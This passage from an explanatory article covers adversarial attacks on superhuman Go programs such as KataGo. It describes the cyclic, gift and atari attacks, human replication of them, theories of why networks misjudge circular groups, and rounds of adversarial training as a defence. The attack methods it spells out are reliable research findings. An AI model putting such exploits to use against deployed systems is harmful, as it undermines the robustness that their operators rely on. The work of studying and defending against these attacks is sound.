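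The patch also introduced a weakness. In a standoff called a seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. A player who isn't allowed to pass may eventually have to make the losing move. An attack trained against the patched program might exploit only this weakness, so it also needs testing against the original. Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it learned a different attack that worked on both versions.

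### Capturing a ring of stones

In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the loop from the outside and captures it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black and searched with 1,600 visits a move.

The adversary played poorly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent, and a strong human player would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary began a small group that any normal player would consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let KataGo control the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps the adversary later, because KataGo tends to ignore moves in areas where it is already strong.

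At move 74 the adversary began to use its "dead" stones. KataGo's stones had started to form a ring around them, and over the next hundred or so moves the adversary slowly built a second ring around KataGo's. At any point until move 189, KataGo could have saved its group with simple moves, including one right beside the group, and still won by a huge margin. After that the group could not escape, and KataGo did not make up the loss in the remaining 109 moves.

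KataGo usually detects the danger far too late. In most games it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still predicts a win many moves after its position has become hopeless.

The attack gives up so much of the board that the adversary tends to win or lose by a very large margin. The team's page *Cyclic attack* has ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5. An opponent who keeps the big group safe will win easily, which helps explain why even novices can beat the adversary.

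A very early, weak version of KataGo also resisted the finished adversary, which did well against later, stronger versions. Pelrine studied this difference in an earlier form of the attack, which also targeted large groups but didn't always need a ring. The early network seemed to misjudge the danger just as badly, but when it was ahead it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Strong players learn to skip these moves because they waste a turn against a competent opponent.

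The adversary could play on boards of 7 by 7 and larger, but it won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the only sizes on which it built the ring. This is good evidence that it wins because of the ring and not some other feature of its odd play.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
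| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary from the 28-stage curriculum took 14 per cent as much computing to train as KataGo. It did slightly better against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits than against the patched version, so its success does not depend on the patch.

KataGo at 4,096 visits is far stronger than any person. Wang and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best human players at a little over 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate that its Elo rating is more than 600 points above the top human's, a lead that predicts about 97 wins in 100 games. These estimates assume that results between ordinary players predict results for other pairings, and that assumption fails when KataGo plays the adversary.

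### How much search helps

The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits to 72 per cent at 10 million, a drop too large to be chance. The smaller drop from 82 per cent at a million visits to 72 per cent could be chance, because it amounts to five games out of 50. The true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere between about 58 and 84 per cent. The researchers also split KataGo's search across 1,024 parallel threads at 10 million visits, compared with 10 at a million, to finish the games in a reasonable time. More threads usually make a program weaker for the same number of visits.

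Wang and colleagues point out that if the adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, that doesn't by itself show that KataGo understands the danger better. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately when KataGo searches more, and it had never trained against a KataGo that made 10 million visits. A program that searches more might also build fewer rings. They compare this to someone who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they hate all mushrooms, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

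To separate these explanations, the researchers tested KataGo without the adversary. Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits in those positions.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---:|---:|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
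| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search therefore corrects many of the mistakes, and none of the three alternative explanations can account for this result. But the positions came from games against an older adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. The finished adversary sets deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 of the older adversary's wins, the average was 6.4.

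Two extra moves can make a trap much harder to find. With ten plausible moves at each step, there would be a million six-move sequences and 100 million eight-move sequences. KataGo's network narrows the search to a small share of these, but this doesn't help when the network gives a low probability to the move KataGo needs.

The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five. Even 10 million visits can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, so searching this much is not a practical defence against the finished adversary. Wang and colleagues accept that unlimited search would find every correct move. They recommend search as one useful defence among others, though their results show that its benefit depends on how well the attacker has prepared for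 it.

The adversary did best with 128 to 600 search visits per move. Searching more did not help and may have made it slightly worse. It appears to have learned a general plan for building the trap that does not require deep calculation in each game.

### Other programs and human attackers

To test whether the weakness was an accident of one network's training run, Wang and colleagues tried the adversary, without retraining, on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other programs that had learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. Both searched deeply enough to win most games against KataGo with 128 visits. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent).

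These rates are low, but a player at the adversary's level would normally win no games against such programs, and even top professionals almost never beat them. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it could carry out its plan only when the other program happened to respond similarly.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games, worked out its strategy and used it himself without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independently run version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits per move.

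His method has the same stages as the adversary's. He places a group for the program to surround, then encircles the ring that forms around it and makes the capture certain before the program responds to the threat. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In one game against JBXKata005, the program's group was already beyond saving at move 189, but the program resigned only after the capture, nearly 40 moves later.

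Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins to help the weaker player. He won after giving the program three, then five and finally nine. With nine stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. The handicap made the attack a little harder to start, because the program's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the beginning. His encirclement at move 141 had many gaps, and the program could easily have saved its stones or captured some of his. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

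Pelrine's results suggest that the 6.1 and 3.5 per cent figures greatly understate how vulnerable these programs are, and mostly reflect how badly the adversary plays against opponents other than KataGo. The pass adversary was similarly specialised. As it trained against KataGo's latest network, its win rate against an earlier one fell to about 22 per cent. A person can recognise the same opportunity in different positions and adapt when a program replies unexpectedly. Pelrine is also a strong player, so he needs to gain far less from the ring than a novice would.

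Other players have since used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, so the weakness is clearly not the result of one unlucky random seed. Ordinary matches between programs had not revealed it. KataGo had beaten Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in its developer's tests, and people had used it for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its weaknesses before.

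### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, crediting The Korea Economic Daily, calls him the first human to defeat KataGo. This can be true only of official matches, because Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier with the cyclic attack. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully describes the result as the first win over KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

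In this match, unlike in Pelrine's games, the human received the handicap. The two stones were worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours for each game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. The human champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had played earlier programs without a handicap, and Lee lost four games to one in 2016 and Ke three to none in 2017.

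Shin lost the first game heavily. In the second, he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo recovered in the middle of the game, and at one point Shin thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he had started that game 18.5 points ahead, and there was no fierce fighting in the middle. The South Korean newspaper 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his win to avoiding fights and concentrating on territory.

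Neither 羊城晚报 nor 信報 mentions a circular group or any other known exploit in reporting Shin's wins, and the scores make the cyclic attack very unlikely. That attack captures a huge group and usually wins by around 100 points or by early resignation. Shin won by keeping part of his head start, which shrank by about 12 points in the second game and 7 in the third. This suggests that KataGo was still the better player in both games, although a player protecting a lead may give up some points for safety.

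The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) also describes a psychological disadvantage for people who play Go programs. When a program leaves an unsettled group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has a reply ready, and so tends not to attack the group. This is usually wise, and it served Shin well. But it would also discourage people from attacking the rings, which KataGo leaves undefended because it has misjudged them.

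## Why Go programs misjudge circular groups

KataGo leaves a ring of its own stones undefended because its network rates the ring as safe. The network judges most other groups correctly, including many that an opponent has surrounded, so an explanation has to account for both the successes and the failure.

### Confident forecasts

In games it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo usually stays more than 99 per cent sure of winning until just before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured how bad these forecasts are with a standard score for predictions, the binary cross-entropy. If a program puts its chance of winning at $p$, it scores

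$$-\ln p\ \text{ if it wins},\qquad -\ln(1-p)\ \text{ if it loses}$$

and lower is better. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.69 whatever happens. A forecast of 99 per cent scores 0.01 if the program wins and 4.6 if it loses, so in these games KataGo would have scored far better by calling every position even. On average, its score came close to the level of ordinary self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end, and games often go on well after the capture.

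In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its network has the same basic design as KataGo's but was trained on many games with rings, which hints that the cause lies partly in the training games.

### Two positions one stone apart

A network like KataGo's processes the board in layers. Each layer computes several grids of numbers, called channels, from the previous layer's grids. The numbers are called activations. To find where in the network rings make a difference, Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one in which changing a single stone had broken the ring. The two positions produced fairly similar activations at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

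The researchers then gave the intact ring to a version of KataGo that had trained on such positions. Its activations differed from the original network's in the same few channels that had changed when they broke the ring, and in much the same way. In those channels, the retrained network responds to an intact ring roughly as the original network responds to a broken one.

One would expect this if the channels carried something like an estimate of a group's safety that was correct for ordinary groups and wrong for rings. But the comparison can't establish that these channels cause the mistake. Testing that would require altering only those channels and seeing whether KataGo's evaluation changed. The comparison also doesn't explain why the network learned to misjudge rings.

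### Counting liberties around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 LessWrong post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer computes its values at a point on the board mainly from the previous layer's values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to spread across the board one point per layer.

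Wu suggests that such a network would easily learn to pass running totals along a group. Each stone takes the total that arrives from one side, adds its own liberties and passes the sum to the other side, and the same happens in the opposite direction. If $l_j$ is the number of liberties next to stone $j$, the count at stone $i$ after $T$ steps is

$$c_i(T)=l_i+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(l_{i-k}+l_{i+k}\right)$$

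In an open line of stones, the liberty totals stop growing once they have reached both ends, and each liberty is counted once. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep circulating and the same liberties are added repeatedly.

A group of 24 stones with one liberty next to every fourth stone has six liberties. The count settles at 6 if the stones form a line, but if they form a ring, a stone with no liberty of its own has a count of 18 after 36 steps. The ring then looks safe because the opponent would need eighteen moves to capture it by this count, when it actually needs six.

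A correct count has to track which stones it has already included, which takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn. Wu compares the faulty rule to a common programming mistake in which code follows connections without recording where it has been, so it works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, shouldn't cause trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears in practically every game.

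Wu also had some direct evidence. When he edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding group no longer formed a ring, but the inner group stayed surrounded, KataGo no longer made the mistake. With the ring intact, the mistake persisted whether the ring's liberties lay outside or were shared with the inner group. The post's author had doubted the theory because KataGo can solve other problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since the ring distinguishes the problems KataGo gets wrong from those it solves. He found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program of the same kind, also badly misjudged his test positions. This is better evidence of a shared fault than the adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, because those wins also depended on whether the adversary could get a ring onto the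 board.

None of this shows that the network counts the way Wu describes. He was more than 70 per cent confident, and only in the broad idea that convolutions and a lack of examples together cause the problem. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), he said that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake, and gave another example of a rule that fails on loops. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and a false eye is one that its owner may eventually have to fill. Players often call an eye false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a looped group called a two-headed dragon, both eyes look false by this test, yet the group lives. A network that relied on the test would underrate such a group. KataGo overrates the rings it loses, so the eye rule can't explain the attack by itself,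 but the example suggests that more than one useful rule fails on loops.

The interview also suggests that distance across the board is a poor explanation on its own for why KataGo misjudges rings. One of Wu's earliest changes to the AlphaZero design was a mechanism that combines information from the whole board within a single layer, and KataGo still misjudges rings with this mechanism. The liberty-counting theory is still plausible, because a summary of the whole board doesn't necessarily show which stones connect to which.

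### A program without convolutions

If convolutions were the cause, a program without them should judge circular groups correctly. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a convolutional network may struggle with a ring larger than the area it processes locally, whereas a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images, processes the whole board at once. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer from scratch, using only games against itself, so that it could not copy the fault from a convolutional program.

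The new program was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker for the same amount of computation, but Tseng and colleagues estimate that it matches the best humans at 32,768 visits a move. With 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*.

The transformer program was still vulnerable. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games when the transformer program used 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78 per cent, even at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that number of visits without computer help. In his game, the circular group could no longer be saved after move 208, and the program played on for a while before resigning.

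The 78 per cent doesn't show that an adversary starting from nothing would have found rings first, because the retrained adversary already built rings before its retraining. The 2.5 per cent is in some ways more telling, since nobody had adapted that attack to the new program. In the four sample wins on the project's page, the adversary won by between 86.5 and 130.5 points. It lost the four sample losses by between 261.5 and 337.5 points, so it is too weak to win even an occasional game by playing well.

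Tseng and colleagues also found that the program misjudges rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. A ring there can't be very long, and a transformer can relate any two points on the board directly, so the ring's size does not explain the mistake.

These results rule out convolutions as a necessary cause, but they don't rule out the faulty count. A transformer could also learn to add up liberties from connected stones over several layers without recording which ones it had included, and a proper record would take up capacity there too. The experiment rules out only the part of Wu's theory about distance. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better.

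One of the professional games adds a little further evidence that a program with a different kind of network can have trouble in the same places as its predecessors. The transformer program lost that game after misplaying the "flying dagger", a very complicated opening pattern that had troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo had overcome this weakness by training on positions that people constructed for the purpose, but the transformer program had no such training.

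Network design seems to affect how bad the problem is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, a hybrid that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. They compared a ten-block version containing three transformer blocks with a network of ten convolutional blocks trained on the same games. Each network played 30 games against the cyclic adversary from each of 24 positions, which came from that adversary's games against KataGo and already contained a ring.

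| Network | Error in judging who owns the ring | Games lost to the adversary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convolutional only | 2.58 | 70.4% |
| Hybrid | 1.07 | 23.9% |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted owner and the true one, on a scale where 1 means Black and −1 means White. A fully confident mistake has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has a squared error of 1. The convolutional network therefore did much worse than if it had always predicted 0, and the hybrid did about the same as if it had. If every prediction were either fully right or fully wrong, the convolutional network would have been wrong 65 per cent of the time and the hybrid 27 per cent. Those figures are close to the shares of games they lost, so misjudging the ring probably accounts for most of the defeats.

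The hybrid was also a somewhat better player in general, winning 60.9 per cent of its games against four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6 per cent for the convolutional network. That gain is modest next to the two-thirds drop in losses to the adversary, so the hybrid does seem to handle rings better. But it still lost nearly a quarter of its games against the adversary, which had never trained against it. The transformer program also looked fairly safe until its adversary trained against it.

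KataGo has since released a transformer-based design, according to *Transformers are here* (2026), an announcement from AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games. AI Sensei now uses the strongest such network and reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results for circular groups, and nobody appears to have published any. Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because KataGo's self-play has included games that start from ring positions since December 2022. If the new networks learned from those games, any improvement might come from the data rather than the design.

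### How rarely rings occur

With convolutions ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely candidate. An agent that plays only against an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way has little incentive to explore, and may settle on a rule for assessing groups that fails badly on circular ones.

Self-play could also reinforce the misjudgement. KataGo's network learns to predict who wins each game. If a vulnerable ring forms in a self-play game, the opponent uses the same network, which rates the ring as safe, so it may never attack. The ring then survives, its owner wins, and the network gets another example in which such a ring was safe. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it would make the few rings that do occur less useful for training.

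Wu guesses that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a rule that ignores them would give the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of games. He says a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news. KataGo's later training gives his estimate some support. When a few tenths of a per cent of its training games were started from ring positions, the network's predictions for many such positions changed dramatically within two months. If rings had already been that common, the extra games should have made little difference.

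Ju and colleagues' experiment bears on this too, although they designed it to test something else. To save computing, they trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play at all. The convolutional network still misjudged the rings. Self-play is therefore no more necessary for the fault than convolutions are. Human games and self-play games have in common that large rings hardly ever appear in them, and a shortage of examples explains the failures of all these networks better than either convolutions or self-play alone. (The network in question was fairly small, and a larger one trained on the same games might have done better.)

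Self-play is still open to the narrower criticism that it rarely produced circular groups, even though a copy of the network that could attack them would have won games by doing so. Training on human games isn't open to this criticism because those games are a fixed collection, whereas self-play generates its own.

Wang's team asked in the LessWrong discussion whether the fault lay with convolutional networks or with AlphaZero-style training, and one commenter replied that it could be both. The commenter imagined a network that can't recognise rings in general. It loses to rings in the top left corner and learns to avoid them there. When its opponent switches to the top right, the network adapts again but forgets how to avoid rings in the top left, and the process repeats around the board indefinitely. In this scenario, the network's limits prevent it from learning a general defence, and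 training cycles among partial ones.

### Why looking ahead doesn't help enough

KataGo's search ought to correct the network's mistakes. The attack may succeed because the capture comes many moves after the decisive mistake, further ahead than the search reaches.

The error can't start with limited search, because the network misjudges rings even without search, and Wu could remove the error by breaking the ring. If the difficulty came from the number of moves before the capture, similar positions without a ring should be about as hard.

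The network's error explains why search detects the danger so late. As long as the ring is still on the board in the positions that the search examines, the network rates it as safe. The rating changes only when a line reaches the capture, which removes the ring. But the search seldom follows such lines that far, because the network gives a low probability to the moves that lead there. This would explain why the estimate collapses only at the last moment, when even a short line ends in the capture.

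More visits can overcome this, but only through a brute-force search for a danger that the network should have recognised immediately. A human player who counts six liberties on the ring and ten on the stones around it knows long before the capture that the ring is in trouble, usually without reading the whole sequence.

### Whether the program lacks a concept

In the one-stone comparison, a few channels of the original network responded strongly to whether the ring was closed, so the network detects a difference but doesn't use it to evaluate the group correctly. This casts doubt on a literal reading of Tseng and colleagues' claim that the best Go programs fail to represent circular shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily.

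These networks do appear to have some concepts a Go player would recognise. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero, describes mapping the activations of a smaller Go network and finding a pattern that closely resembled predicted territory. KataGo couldn't beat professionals without judging the safety of ordinary groups very well.

Commenters on *Go has been un-solved* debated whether KataGo's failure counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some concepts fit the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. Liberties look like an ideal case because the rules of Go are simple and depend on them directly. The post counted the failure against the hypothesis. One commenter agreed, saying that KataGo had learned a concept that matches liberties almost everywhere in normal play but differs from them under attack.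 Wu answered that there are two simple ways to count liberties, and that ordinary games contain almost nothing to distinguish them. Counting each liberty once is more elegant mathematically, but adding up totals without tracking which liberties have already been counted is easier to compute, so a network is likely to learn that.

If Wu's account is right, it is more accurate to say that KataGo has a concept of a safe group whose limits depend on the games it trained on than to say that it lacks the concept. The rules of Go define a liberty the same way for a line of stones and a ring of stones, and a context-invariant strategy would treat them alike.

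In an interview that Go Magic published, Wu said that two-headed dragons can fool human players at first too. A person can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of each of its many variations. After years of training on positions with rings, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge, but according to Wu it still fails when a large enough ring coincides with the wrong combination of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups.

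## Training Go programs to resist the attacks

If KataGo misjudges rings because they rarely came up in its training, the obvious remedy is to train it on them. Its developer, David Wu, began doing so in December 2022, when Wang and colleagues disclosed the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues later tried a more intensive version, alternately training a network and its attacker. Each defence stopped the attacks used in its training, but the researchers then beat it with new ones.

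### Three standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define a standard for each of the three goals they set in place of zero exploitability. Human robustness means that a program never makes a losing mistake that a person would have avoided. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, a phrase borrowed from patent law. The program fails if that person, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally have got a much better result.

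The observer chooses when the person steps in, because to make that choice the person would need either to foresee the program's failures or to play better than it throughout, and nobody plays better than KataGo. The condition about intention excludes lucky escapes, such as when beginners save a group with a defensive move they had no good reason to make.

Training-compute robustness is the amount of computing an attacker needs. If $\mathcal T$ is the set of available ways to train an adversary, $C(\tau)$ is the cost of method $\tau$, and $w(\tau)$ is the share of games that the resulting adversary wins, then

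$$R_p=\min_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\{\,C(\tau) : w(\tau)\ge 1-p\,\}$$

With $p=0.5$, the adversary has to win at least half its games. Nobody can try every method, so a successful attack shows only that $R_p$ is no higher than the resources that attack used. The resources used to train the program are also an upper bound on $R_p$, because an equally good copy would win half its games against the original. An attacker with the program's weights could copy it without any training, so the standard makes sense only for attackers without the weights, like those in these experiments.

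Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If a program needs a larger increase in search to beat an adversary than to beat its copy, the extra search isn't correcting its mistakes efficiently.

A program can meet one standard and fail the others. Suppose it often loses to an attack at 512 visits a move but almost never at 4,096. It recovers well with more search, but the attack may have taken little compute to develop, and a person might have avoided the mistake.

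### Starting games from ring positions

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Wu then added similar positions found by Go players online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo had used the technique before, and it starts about 14 per cent of its self-play games from unusual positions of various kinds. Keeping the share of cyclic-attack positions tiny protects the program's strength in ordinary games.

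The old attack gradually stopped working. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. The undefended network had lost all 1,000 games under the same conditions.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the May 2023 network. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games, or 47 per cent, when KataGo made 4,096 visits a move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo made 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

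The same thing happened twice more. By December 2023, KataGo had generated more than three times as much data with ring positions included as it had by May 2023. Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary against it and another adversary that used a different method, the gift attack. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 neither adversary posed much of a threat. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring.

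| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
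| May 2024 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The newest attack's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 65 to 75 per cent. The adversaries had different amounts of training, and the May 2023 network had a different design from the later two, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. All three figures are well below the 97 per cent that the original adversary achieved against the undefended network, so training on the ring positions helped.

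The figures also do not show the full extent of each network's weakness. When Tseng and colleagues tried the large-ring adversary on the December 2023 network, it won 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 per cent for the adversary trained against that network. The large-ring adversary did better even though its last stage of training had used only about a quarter as much computing. The researchers suspect that the earlier adversary, which built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

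Pelrine also beat the December 2023 network without computer help, even though KataGo had by then trained on ring positions for a year. When he copied the adversary that trained against this network, he needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, he won by setting up a move that threatened the ring and also threatened a valuable capture elsewhere, and KataGo failed to save the ring. The large ring was much easier to copy, and Pelrine won with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

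### The gift attack

Most Go rulesets prevent endless repetition with a superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. The gift attack exploits this rule. Suppose White has surrounded a black group that will die unless it gets a second eye, and a single white stone sits in a small space inside the group.

1. White adds a second stone next to the first, for no good reason.
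2. Black captures both with one stone.
3. White would like to capture that stone in return, but doing so would leave a single white stone in the space, exactly as before. Superko forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere, and Black completes the second eye. The group is now permanently safe.

In one sample game, KataGo offered the gift at move 344, and the adversary's group was safe three moves later. KataGo still seemed ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side of the board at move 366 and lost. White can escape the trap by making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, because the board then no longer matches the earlier position. An attacker therefore needs to leave White few such threats.

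Tseng and colleagues find the gift strange because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. Even without such a rule, the gift would gain nothing. KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, says that the exact form of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, and that similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, where the order of moves makes them harmless. When he changed the superko rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions did not change. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless but never learned the exception.

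This is an unusual failure of context invariance. Unlike the Pong agents in an earlier section, which reacted to something irrelevant, KataGo ignored a rule that mattered. Both failures come from the training distribution, since a rule that almost never changes the result barely affects the average reward.

The developer found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift adversary's games, so the training on ring positions did not create this weakness. The adversary nevertheless won no games against the undefended network, even when that network used only 4 visits per move. Evidently it could bring about such positions only against the network it had trained on.

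Search corrects the mistake fairly easily, since KataGo needs to look only two or three moves ahead. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits a move. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at one visit a move but failed at 256 and 512. He suggests that the attacker must draw enough of KataGo's search to the area for it to play the gift there, but not so much that the search finds the result. A cyclic attack doesn't need this balance, because it works better the less KataGo searches around the ring.

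### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with iterated adversarial training. They started with the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. They trained the network until it stopped improving against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds.

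In each round, the network played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Because it learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own in games with the adversary, about a tenth of its training positions came from those games. The researchers chose this share after preliminary tests in which a fifth or more often made the network much weaker at ordinary Go, and a twentieth or less made it slower to learn the defence. Even with a tenth, the final network was weaker than the undefended one, losing 66 per cent of their games when both made 4,096 visits, though it was still far stronger than any person.

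Each network soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the latest adversary when it made 256 visits a move. It seldom won every game, even though the adversary was a very weak player by ordinary standards.

The networks also kept their defences against earlier attacks. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The networks therefore did not cycle between partial defences, the way a LessWrong commenter had imagined they might. Both sides improved, since later networks beat earlier adversaries and later adversaries beat earlier networks.

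But the final network was still vulnerable to a new attack. The researchers trained a ninth adversary against it purely as a test, and this adversary won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. The adversary got the network to build a ring around a small diamond of four stones.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the final network against an adversary from outside the series, which was a stricter test because the ninth adversary had been through every round with its opponent. They took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet discovered rings, and trained it against the final network using less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the network. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

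This adversary found its own ring attack, which relies on bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can play beside that stone to keep the pairs connected. The adversary leads the network to build a large ring containing several of these joints, surrounds it, and then threatens to cut one of them. The network makes the connecting move, which leaves its own ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. In the sample game on the website's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary surrounded the ring over more than 100 moves, and the network made the fatal connection at move 222.

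The researchers call it the atari attack, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, and the network would have saved the ring by capturing one of them.

Another new adversary, whose training started from the finished version of the original, had almost the same results, winning 91 per cent of games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. It passes on its first few turns. When it plays Black, the network could win at once by passing too, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. The researchers expect that without the setting they would have ended up with a different cyclic attack.

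The adversaries had used 600 visits against the victims' 512. To test whether they won only because they searched more, Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search and left the victims' at 512. With 64 visits, the two adversaries just described and the gift adversary won between 55 and 91 per cent of games. With no search at all, they still won between 13 and 29 per cent.

### What attack and defence cost

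The researchers measure computing in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work by one V100 graphics processor. The last column below gives the most visits the network made in the games the adversary trained on, a rough indication of how far the attack got.

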